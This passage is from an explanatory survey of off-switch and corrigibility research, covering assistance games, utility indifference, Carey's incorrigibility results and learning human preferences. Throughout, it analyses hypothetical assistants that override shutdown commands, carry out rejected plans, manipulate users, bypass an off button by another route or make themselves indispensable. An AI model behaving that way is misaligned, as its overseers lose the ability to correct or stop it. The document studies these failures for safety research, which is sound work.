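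The robot then waits more readily but makes worse use of the signal. In the simulations, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Adding more uncertainty increased Δ but reduced the value to the customer, and that value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

An off switch lets the human veto a plan but not suggest a better one, which helps explain the loss. Suppose a robot can cook one of ten dishes. The customer's favourite is worth 10 and the others are worth 1 each, so a rational customer will accept any of them rather than go hungry. If the robot uses a signal that identifies the favourite 80% of the time, it earns 8.2 on average. If it ignores the signal and picks a dish at random, it earns 1.9, a loss of 6.3. With only two dishes, a random pick would earn 5.5, so ignoring the signal would lose only 2.7.

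Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also expect that giving a system an incentive to accept oversight will become harder as its decisions become more complex.

### Uncertainty or indifference

An older approach tries to make the machine indifferent to being switched off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

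Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this idea in a model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers either press the button or don't, and then the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards it for shutting down after a press. If U_S pays too little, the agent will try to prevent a press. If it pays too much, the agent will try to cause one, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action, a:

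f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

For example, if the agent expects a utility of 50 when left running and 5 when shut down, the correction adds 45 to the shutdown case. The agent now expects 50 either way, so it has no incentive to make shutdown more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with this design. One is that the agent has no reason to make sure that the machines it builds also shut down. If it writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that they stop when someone presses the button.

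An agent compensated for being shut down also has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose U_N gives the agent 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The correction makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button goes unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. A robot in the off-switch game would gain nothing from such an arm, since it receives no compensation for being shut down.

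Uncertainty can give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working, whereas indifference only removes the reason to disable it. But indifference works for any U_N and doesn't require the human to be rational. In the off-switch game, the robot must already aim to maximize the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown, describes building a robot with that aim as a difficult open problem.

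Soares and colleagues had also considered uncertainty about the utility function and rejected it as a solution. They imagined an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. This agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging people. In the terms of the off-switch game, it assigns zero probability to its whole plan having negative value, so it has no positive incentive to wait. The off-switch theorem is consistent with this objection, because it guarantees a positive incentive only for a robot that thinks U could be positive or negative.

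In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) compare the approaches in one formal framework. They credit a later variant, causal indifference, with fixing the problem of machines that build other machines, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. They prove that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever this is better for the human, provided that the agent knows the human's values and everything the human has observed, the agent controls its own shutdown, and the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

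Even so, shutting down when that would be best is different from shutting down when told to. In their main example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user wants, and then does the opposite of what the user tells it. It still shuts down in exactly the cases where it should. The user gets good results but isn't in control, and would be badly served if they changed their mind and the chatbot didn't notice.

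### The limits that the authors stated

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as a deliberately simple model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. They assume that the human acts at least roughly in line with a utility function and that the robot already aims to serve it. The robot makes only one decision and faces no penalty for disabling the switch. They left it to future work to add such a penalty, repeated decisions, a second human, a human who is unsure of the robot's plans, and errors in the robot's model. Other researchers have since studied several of these extensions, and *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether deference carries over to groups of AI agents.

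"The Off-Switch Game" notes a further important limitation, which is that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. In the worked example, a robot that could learn U exactly in this way would expect to earn 8, compared with 6.8 from waiting for a human who is wrong one time in ten, so it would do better to disable the switch.

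## Does the off-switch result hold in more realistic games?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant unsure of an action's value should defer to a rational human. In their game, the assistant proposes one action in a single round, loses nothing by asking, and faces a human who knows everything relevant that it knows. Real assistants handle more than one decision and often know things their users don't. In the games below, the assistant still has a correct prior and a correct model of the human unless otherwise noted, so a failure to defer comes from the game rather than a designer's mistake.

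### Longer jobs, longer plans and costly questions

Suppose a household assistant works for 100 rounds and can tidy the desk or water the plants. Each task is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round to its user. The assistant proposes tidying, and the user, who likes the desk as it is, tells it to switch off. If there were only one round, the assistant should comply, because tidying would earn −1 and shutting down earns 0. But with 99 rounds left, the assistant should ignore the command, because it can sit out this round and propose watering the plants in the next. Watering has an even chance of earning +1 in every remaining round, so staying on is worth 49.5 on average.

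The problem is that the user can only answer "go ahead" or "switch off". Someone who dislikes the tidying but wants the plants watered has to say "switch off", and the assistant is right to conclude that they object only to the tidying. Adding a third answer, "not that, but stay on", solves this. A rational user will then say "switch off" only if nothing else the assistant could do would help, so the assistant has no reason to resist.

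Longer jobs also involve longer plans, which people judge less reliably. Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the user gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If the assistant initially gave the plan an 80% chance of being good, a "stop" lowers this to about 31%, so the assistant should comply. If it started at 98%, a "stop" lowers this only to about 84%. The plan is then still worth about 5.3 on average, so the assistant should carry it out against the user's orders.

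Errors probably become more common as plans get longer. If a user misjudges one step in a hundred, and a single misjudged step is enough to make their verdict on the plan wrong, they will be wrong about 10% of ten-step plans and 63% of hundred-step plans. If the plan has an 80% chance of being good, waiting for the user's verdict stops being worthwhile once the user is wrong more than a third of the time, which at this error rate happens when a plan has more than 40 steps.

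The assistant can fix this by asking easier questions. It can propose a simple rule, such as checking with the user before every step, and then ask about each step separately. If the user answers these questions wrongly 1% of the time, even the assistant that was 98% confident should comply with a "stop". However, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the job.

Each question takes up the user's time, so the assistant should ask only if the answer is worth more than the interruption. Suppose rinsing a plate is worth +1 with probability 99% and −1 with probability 1%. Asking a rational user first raises the expected value by 0.01. If each interruption reduces the value by 0.05, asking about 100 plates loses the user 5 and gains them 1 on average, so the assistant should rinse the plates without asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem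 as a signalling game*, prove that if sending messages reduces the payoff, an assistant that is certain of what the human wants should never defer, even to a rational human. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the assistant for communicating.

Making questions less burdensome would restore some of the deference, but few people would want an assistant that asked before touching every plate. The assistant that rinses plates unasked still stops if its user tells it to, and the household assistant that refuses to switch off still leaves the desk alone. Both fail a strict test of corrigibility, but they behave cautiously enough that it may make more sense to treat corrigibility as a matter of degree. It is an open question how far a system can depart from full deference and still be safe. The assistant that is confident in its long plan is more worrying because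 it carries out the plan its user rejected, and the user loses 20 if they were right to reject it.

### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. The human is rational, there is one round, and asking questions does not reduce the payoff. As in CIRL, the paper looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

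In their smallest example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
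|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user on version 1.0 refuses, because they don't know which code the assistant has and the possible payoffs, +3 and −5, average −1. A user on version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The pair therefore earn an average of 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant never asked, the best expected payoff would be 0.5.

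The assistant's best policy is to run legacy code without asking the user, and to ask only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0 when asked, but can no longer block legacy code on version 1.0 for fear of a crash. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, yet the user's expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make all the decisions without any loss. The original off-switch game is a case where this player is the human. It might seem to follow that giving the human more information would always make the assistant defer more. A variant of the file game with three versions and two new kinds of code is a counterexample:

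| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The user then agrees only when the version is 2.0, and the pair earn 1 on average. If the user can see the whole number and the assistant still always asks, the user refuses only when the version is 1.0, and the pair earn about 1.17. But they can earn 1.33 if the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, because the code then runs in every case except the one with a payoff of −5. No pair of policies could achieve this when the user couldn't tell version 1.0 from 1.1.

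Making the assistant less informed can backfire too, by leading it to ask the human less often. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant decides whether to try to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask when there are few or some and go ahead when there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few.

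Communication solves the problem in the first file game. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision, and the expected payoff would rise to 2, the maximum. More generally, an assistant that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the expected payoff.

Partial communication is less reliable. Garber and colleagues describe games in which one extra message changes the assistant from always deferring to deferring arbitrarily rarely. The assistant uses its messages to help the human distinguish the cases where their judgement is most useful, and handles the remaining case alone, which can be by far the most common. This matters in practice because a person can't take in everything a capable assistant has observed.

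Garber and colleagues also model a human who considers only their own observations and ignores what the assistant's question reveals. More information can still make the assistant defer less to this person and can also lower the payoff. An assistant that controlled what they saw could therefore have an incentive to keep them less informed. The paper leaves open how often such situations arise in the real world.

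### Humans who make mistakes or can't choose

Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs with some probability as a rational person who, with that probability, wants the opposite. The assistant then faces a rational opponent whose goals it doesn't know, which is a standard problem in game theory. This model allows for any pattern of error, but only because the human has two possible answers. With three, as in the repaired household game, a wrong answer need not be the worst one. Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who minimises their own utility is an odd model of human error, and that the assistant in this version never learns what the person wants.

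For a noisily rational human and an assistant with a bell-shaped belief, Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact boundary. The assistant should wait if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its belief about the action's value, and β measures how noisy the human is. In the earlier illustration of a toddler in an autonomous car, μ was 10, σ was 1 and β was 20. The right-hand side is then only 0.025, far below 10. The car would need a standard deviation of at least 20 before it should wait for the toddler.

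Benavoli and colleagues add learning to the game. In their example, a person compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the assistant estimates the person's taste from these comparisons. Given a new recipe, the assistant can then cook it, stick with the old one or let the person decide. This is a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player, who acts on it.

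The main results match those of the original game. In particular, an assistant that is certain of what the person wants should never defer if the person makes random errors.

The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's taste never deferred. Assistants that represented their uncertainty with any of three approximate methods sometimes deferred, and the choice of method made little difference. The first result follows directly from the theorem, so the more useful finding is that a rough measure of uncertainty can be enough for an assistant to defer.

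A person may also be unable to tell two options apart. Suppose the old risotto is worth 5 and the new one 5.5, but the person can't detect differences smaller than 1. Benavoli and colleagues represent the result of asking as a pair of both values, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision. If the penalty is 0.2, asking yields 4.8 and 5.3, so an assistant that knows the true values does better by cooking the new recipe.

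An uncertain assistant has to compare a set of possible payoffs from deferring with the single payoff it expects from acting. Under a cautious rule, it defers only if the lowest payoff in the set is at least as good as the best alternative, while a more lenient rule requires this only of the highest payoff. Two assistants with identical beliefs can therefore behave differently if their designers chose different rules.

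People may also have several aims that they can't trade off, such as taste and health. One option then clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. With a rational human, no other option clearly beats deferring, but deferring may not clearly beat acting either. The assistant may therefore defer but doesn't have to, a much weaker guarantee than the original theorem gives. Benavoli and colleagues expect assistants to defer more in such cases, because several aims are harder to learn than one, but they don't prove this.

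### Two assistants with one supervisor

Agrawal and colleagues study several assistants that answer to the same human. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, assistants that would each defer alone will also defer together. Even a small departure from additivity can change the result.

Suppose each assistant expects its own action to be worth 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1, and the human has a β of 1. An assistant should act without asking only if it expects to add more than 0.5, so either one would wait if it were alone. Suppose also that doing both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. If one assistant acts, the other can expect to add 0.55 by acting too, so it should also act without asking. The same reasoning applies to the first assistant, so if both act, neither has a reason to change its policy. This can happen even when both have correct beliefs. It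 could not happen with a perfectly rational human, who would always choose the best combination of actions, so neither assistant would ever lose anything by waiting.

Agrawal and colleagues also give an example in which this behaviour is harmful by the assistants' own estimates. Two assistants each control an advertising campaign, and each expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose it. If one waits while the other launches, the supervisor may choose to run only the other's campaign, so each launches to prevent this. Their expected payoffs are −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited. However, the example requires the assistants to hold opposite beliefs about the same campaigns, which can't both be right.

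### When a CIRL assistant shuts down at the right time

Carey and Everitt study a more general game, in which the assistant can act before the human decides whether to ask for shutdown and then chooses whether to comply. They call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the human's information implies that continuing would be worse on average. It may also shut down when it doesn't need to. They prove that a CIRL assistant has this property under four conditions:

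- The assistant knows the human's values by the time it decides whether to shut down. In the off-switch game, it needed only the right probabilities.
- The assistant's decision determines whether shutdown happens. This condition fails if the assistant has created other programs that keep running after it stops.
- The human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better. The household user who had to say "switch off" to reject the tidying breaks this condition, as does anyone who rejects a good plan by mistake. But the human may fail to ask when shutdown is needed.
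- The assistant knows everything the human has observed when deciding whether to ask for shutdown. The assistant in the file game doesn't meet this condition, because it can't see the version number.

Carey and Everitt give further conditions under which a shutdown-aligned system will also obey the requests it actually receives. It must not always shut down, its decision must determine whether shutdown happens, and shutting down must not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. It must also never rule out that shutdown is best when the human asks for it, or when the human fails to ask for a needed shutdown. They acknowledge that these assumptions and the four conditions for CIRL hold only in restricted circumstances.

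### Which refusals would the human endorse?

In the games with one assistant and correct models, the assistant refuses to defer only when refusing raises the human's expected payoff. A user who understood the file game would want the assistant to run legacy code without asking, even though they sometimes lose 1 as a result. Someone who wanted their plants watered would be glad that the household assistant had stayed on. The assistant that overrides a "stop" because it is confident in its plan is also right on average, although its user bears the loss when it is wrong.

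But Garber and colleagues note that the payoff in the model may be only the closest match to what a person acts to maximise, and may leave out some of what they want. It might, for example, leave out a wish to have the final say, in which case an assistant could avoid shutdown in a way that maximises the modelled payoff but that the person would reject.

Carey and Everitt test for this by asking what would happen if the human changed their mind. The earlier chatbot, which does the opposite of what its user asks, fails this test. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would give them a payoff of −1, whereas shutting down would give them 0. Carey and Everitt prove that to pass the test for every change of mind that doesn't make the human less watchful, an assistant must obey shutdown requests and ensure that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed.

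Even an assistant that passes can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it ran an electricity network and switching it off would cause a blackout, a well-informed operator might decide to leave it on. The operator would be making the right choice at that point, but might never have agreed to become so dependent on the assistant.

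## What happens when the assistant's prior or reward model is wrong?

The off-switch theorem assumes that the assistant starts with the right probabilities, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume "for now" when they define the game. An assistant with the wrong probabilities still picks whatever it expects to be best for the human, but its expectations don't match what the human will get.

Take the earlier action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. With the right prior, the assistant should wait for the human's answer as long as the human errs less than a third of the time. Now suppose the assistant believes the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. It expects 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 from acting at once. If the human errs at rate e, it expects waiting to be worth

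0.99 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.01 × e × 20 = 9.9 − 10.1e.

The assistant expects acting and deferring to be worth the same when the human's error rate, e, is 0.2/10.1, so it stops deferring once the human errs more than about 2% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, it acts at once because it expects acting to be worth about 0.3 more than waiting. In reality, acting is worth 4, and waiting would have been worth 7.4.

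If this assistant could ask and then decide for itself, it would go ahead even after a "no", like the earlier assistant that was confident in its long plan. A second, independent "no" would lower its probability that the action is good to about 22%, and it would stop. Evidence can therefore correct this prior, but in the off-switch game the assistant acts before it receives any. If it had given the bad outcome a probability of zero, no number of refusals would stop it, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

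### A sign error in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied an error of this irreparable kind. In Carey's game, the human gives orders and the assistant decides whether to follow them. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

One can picture the abstract game as an assistant's choice between clearing out a garage and just sweeping the floor. θ is 1 if the owner treasures the garage's contents and 0 if they are junk. Clearing the garage is worth 2 − 52θ to the owner, and sweeping is worth 1. Nine times in ten, the assistant has the right reward function and only has to learn θ. One time in ten, its reward function has the wrong sign and values clearing at 2 + 52θ, and the assistant doesn't know that this error is possible.

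| | Junk (θ = 0) | Treasured (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Clearing, according to the faulty assistant | 2 | 54 |
| Sweeping | 1 | 1 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 |

The faulty assistant clears the garage whatever the owner orders, because it values clearing at 2 or 54 and sweeping at 1. The owner treasures the contents in half of these cases, so 5% of games end with a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Even with the best possible orders, the game is worth −1.05 to the owner.

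Suppose the owner can now press an off button after the assistant has opened the garage but before it has thrown anything away. An assistant with the right reward function would stop when told to. The faulty one carries on, because it expects 2 or 54 from clearing and would get 0 for switching off. The button therefore doesn't prevent the loss of 50 in 5% of cases.

Evidence about θ doesn't help either. If the owner explains that everything in the garage is precious, the faulty assistant becomes more inclined to clear it, because it now expects a reward of 54. It also learns nothing from a command to switch off. Its human model assumes that the owner gives the best order at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Under the faulty reward function, switching off is never the best order, so the assistant interprets the command as a mistake whether θ is 0 or 1, and its belief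 stays at 50–50. Even ten such commands in a row, which have a probability below 10⁻²⁰ under its model, wouldn't change that belief, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other and the commands are equally improbable under both.

The owner does better if the programmers hard-code the assistant to obey the button. The owner can then always order it to sweep, and press the button if it starts clearing instead. This earns 1 when the assistant works properly and 0 when it is faulty, which averages 0.9. An owner who ordered it to clear junk and sweep around treasures would average 1.45.

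However, this gain disappears if the assistant can reach the same result by a route on which the button doesn't work, such as a back door to the garage. The faulty assistant expects clearing to be worth 28 on average and thinks there is a small chance that the owner will press the button by mistake. If the detour doesn't lower the reward, even a tiny chance of a mistaken press is reason enough to take it. The loss of 50 in 5% of cases then returns, and the game again has a negative value.

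Carey (2018), in the conference version of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tried two ways to remove this incentive. The first gives the assistant a reward of 100 for shutting down. The faulty assistant then shuts down, but so does the working one, and the owner gets nothing. The second is a simple form of utility indifference, in which shutting down gives the assistant the reward it would have expected from continuing from the point where the button works. The owner's safety then depends on tiny differences in reward. If avoiding the button lowers the assistant's reward by 0.01, it goes past the button and lets the owner stop it. If avoiding the button raises its reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button.

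Carey chose the size and frequency of the losses. If sign errors affected fewer than about 6% of assistants, the owner would gain on average even without a button. But rarer errors wouldn't make the button any more useful when an error occurred. Carey also notes that a wrong prior can produce the same failures and a wrong discount rate can cause related ones.

### The advantage of disobedience

Carey's result may seem to contradict a theorem by Milli and colleagues, who introduced the kind of game that Carey adapted. They define a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with following orders:

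Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)].

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which acts on the mean of its belief about θ, never has a negative advantage in a repeated game where each round is independent of the last. In the long run, its advantage is larger when the human is less rational, because it has more mistakes to correct. It also takes longer to reach that advantage, because a less rational human's orders are less informative.

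In the simulations, the robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. An owner would want this from a robot that was right about θ. But the theorem requires the robot to have the correct belief given the evidence, and an assistant with a sign error does not.

Milli and colleagues knew that their result depended on the robot having correct models of human preferences and behaviour. They think these models will almost certainly be wrong, and warn that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". They tested robots with the wrong list of features, which are the properties of an action that a person might care about. The parameter θ gives each feature a weight. In their simulations, the true reward depended on ten features, and some robots considered fewer or more.

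Robots whose reward models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always followed orders. For example, if a kitchen robot has no feature for smell, an order to throw out fish that looks fine will seem like a mistake. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, since they had more ways to make sense of an order, but they still learned to ignore bad orders eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

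They also recommend a simpler way to estimate θ, maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the human's orders most probable. The best possible robot weighs the orders against its prior, so it can go wrong if it misjudges how noisy the human is. If a robot uses maximum likelihood and the human is noisily rational, misjudging the noise only scales every weight in the estimate by the same factor. This doesn't change which action looks best, so the robot acts as it would have with the right noise level. Whether people are noisily rational is a separate question.

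### Checking for a wrong model

The maximum likelihood robot also follows the first order it receives if some θ would make that order the best one, provided the designer allows large enough weights in θ. A robot of this type cannot follow an order that isn't best under any θ, which is why Carey's faulty assistant ignores the off button.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten rounds in their simulations). For each round, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If the actions nearly always match, it starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise it concludes that its model is probably wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the right features did no worse. *Corrigible Assistance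 in One Round* mentions a similar safeguard, in which a robot that sees actions it can't explain loses confidence and doesn't act.

A trial period would also catch the sign error in the garage example. An owner with treasured possessions would keep ordering the assistant to sweep, but no value of θ in the faulty reward function makes sweeping the best choice. The assistant would notice this mismatch before throwing anything away.

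Carey therefore uses a different error as a counterexample. In each round, the human chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the assistant's world model represents both as a single action. Because the assistant sees only one option, it predicts the human's choice perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the assistant will ignore every later instruction to do so. The test can detect an error only through wrong predictions, and this error prevents the assistant from noticing them.

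### Replies to the objection

A hard-coded off switch can limit the harm from a faulty assistant if the two fail independently. This matters for one reply to Carey, which is that every safety method fails under some error and an off switch can have bugs too. Suppose the assistant can't avoid the switch, and the switch's own separate bugs make it fail one time in a hundred. The switch would then reduce the contribution of the worst cases from −2.5 to −0.025. An assistant that obeys only when obeying scores higher under its reward function has no such backup, because the same error causes both the harm and the refusal to stop.

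Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claimed that deference would survive this kind of error, and they left that question to future work. Three of the four then wrote *Should Robots be Obedient?* with Milli, and it appeared a few months before Carey's paper. Carey disagrees with them about the purpose of an off switch. Carey wants one that works as a last resort, after the assistant has already disobeyed, and argues that it shouldn't depend on a flawless prior and reward function.

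A designer could instead try to make the assistant doubt more of its assumptions. Suppose the faulty assistant in the garage assigned a 10% probability to its reward function having the wrong sign. It would then start with a 5% probability that clearing the garage would have a reward of −50. A rational owner would command it to switch off only if clearing was harmful, so that command would raise the probability to at least 84%, and the assistant would stop.

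This works because the designer anticipated sign errors. Carey argues that to cover every error, the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain their own errors.

Carey proposes a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously. The module would override the rest of the system when it detected a shutdown command. Even if its prior or reward function was wrong, the assistant would also need to have a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's work, describes such modules as an additional line of defence for systems that learn what people want.

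Carey isn't rejecting CIRL, and thinks it "quite feasible" to describe a system like this within the framework. But Carey doesn't provide a design, and the detour around the button shows why one is hard to find. Engineers can verify that a module will stop the assistant when the module receives a command, but they also need to know that the assistant won't block the command from reaching the module.

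### Deference as a separate objective

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, drops the idea that deference should come from uncertainty and rewards it directly. The assistant has five objectives, in order of priority:

- Wait for the human's approval before acting.
- Keep the off switch working.
- Tell the truth.
- Avoid irreversible side effects.
- Do the task.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights chosen so that no gain on the lower ones can justify acting without approval. Suppose the task is worth between −20 and 20 and the mildest side effect scores −0.5. Weights of 143, 83, 82, 81 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and acting at once scores −1, so after weighting, waiting scores 2 × 143 = 286 more. Acting at once can't gain anything on the off switch, because waiting already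 gets the best possible score there. It could gain at most 164 on truthfulness, 81 on side effects and 40 on the task, or 285 in all.

The proof uses only the limits on the task reward, so the reward doesn't have to be correct. An assistant with Carey's sign error would therefore still ask before clearing the garage and let the human decide, as long as its weights allowed for stakes of that size. The same is true of the assistant with the overconfident prior.

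The other objectives do have to be right. Nayebi proves that if the assistant has learned only approximate versions of them, its chance of acting without approval, lying or causing irreversible side effects grows at most in proportion to the error. The abstract describes this error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error in any possible situation. Such a bound is much harder to guarantee, because a learned objective can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare emergency.

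The guarantee for longer tasks is more restricted. The assistant might act without permission now to earn more reward later, so the proof requires the immediate benefit of waiting to exceed anything the assistant could gain in future rounds. If the discount factor is one half or more, giving deference more weight can't meet this condition, because it raises the stakes in future rounds by at least as much. Even at one half, a reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the condition rules out most assistants that plan ahead. Nayebi suggests capping rewards to avoid this problem. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* acknowledges that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

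Other recent work also separates shutdown from the assistant's estimate of what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to an assistance game and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about everything else. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when an AI agent should receive human oversight if people can provide only a limited amount, and it doesn't try to infer the human's reward function.

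The design that makes Nayebi's assistant reliable also makes it defer to people it shouldn't. It waits for approval however poor the human's judgement is, so it would give the toddler in the autonomous car an off switch. It can also do harm with the human's permission. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant asks for approval, tells the truth, gets a "yes" and takes the harmful action.

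To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi therefore adds two assumptions from Carey and Everitt. Shutting down immediately must not, on average, leave people worse off than a neutral baseline, and the human must always switch the assistant off when their information implies that continuing would be worse. Someone who wrongly approves one bad action in twenty doesn't meet the second condition, so the guarantee no longer applies. Deferring to such a person can still be worthwhile, as it was for the action worth +10 or −20.

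## Can a correct model of human choice be found?

Carey's faulty assistant had the wrong reward function. An assistant that considers all the right reward functions can still go wrong if it misunderstands how people act on what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An assistant that knows people underestimate how long tasks take would conclude that the student wanted to meet the deadline. One that attributes the lateness to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

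### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The assistant sees only the policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

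Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee. Two explanations are:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | Planner | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest value | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest value | Tea |

An assistant would make tea if it believed the first explanation and coffee if it believed the second. Watching the person in other cafés wouldn't show which is correct, because the person would make the same choices there under either explanation.

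The second explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only a minus sign and a swap of "highest" for "lowest", so the two programs are about equally long.

Preferring simple explanations may even lead to bad ones. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and "this person wants nothing and just acts this way" contains almost nothing more. A realistic explanation must also specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are therefore longer. They conclude that designers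 have to supply some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Even then, he argues, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

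The table predicts the person perfectly, but an assistant that only imitated those predictions would do no better than the person. To do better, the assistant has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, which doesn't help here because the predictions are already perfect. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

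In CIRL the person can also teach and answer questions, but Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say, so somebody still has to specify how a person's words relate to what they want.

### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn the planner as well as the reward function. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids. Six were noiseless: one optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two that discounted the future inconsistently. The other six were noisy versions of these.

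That isn't enough to escape the impossibility result, so the researchers tried two further assumptions. In one version, the network knew the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations and could learn the planner from those. In the other, it knew no rewards but started out imitating an optimal planner. The researchers then measured how much reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum:

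| Planner used to infer the rewards | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned alongside the rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
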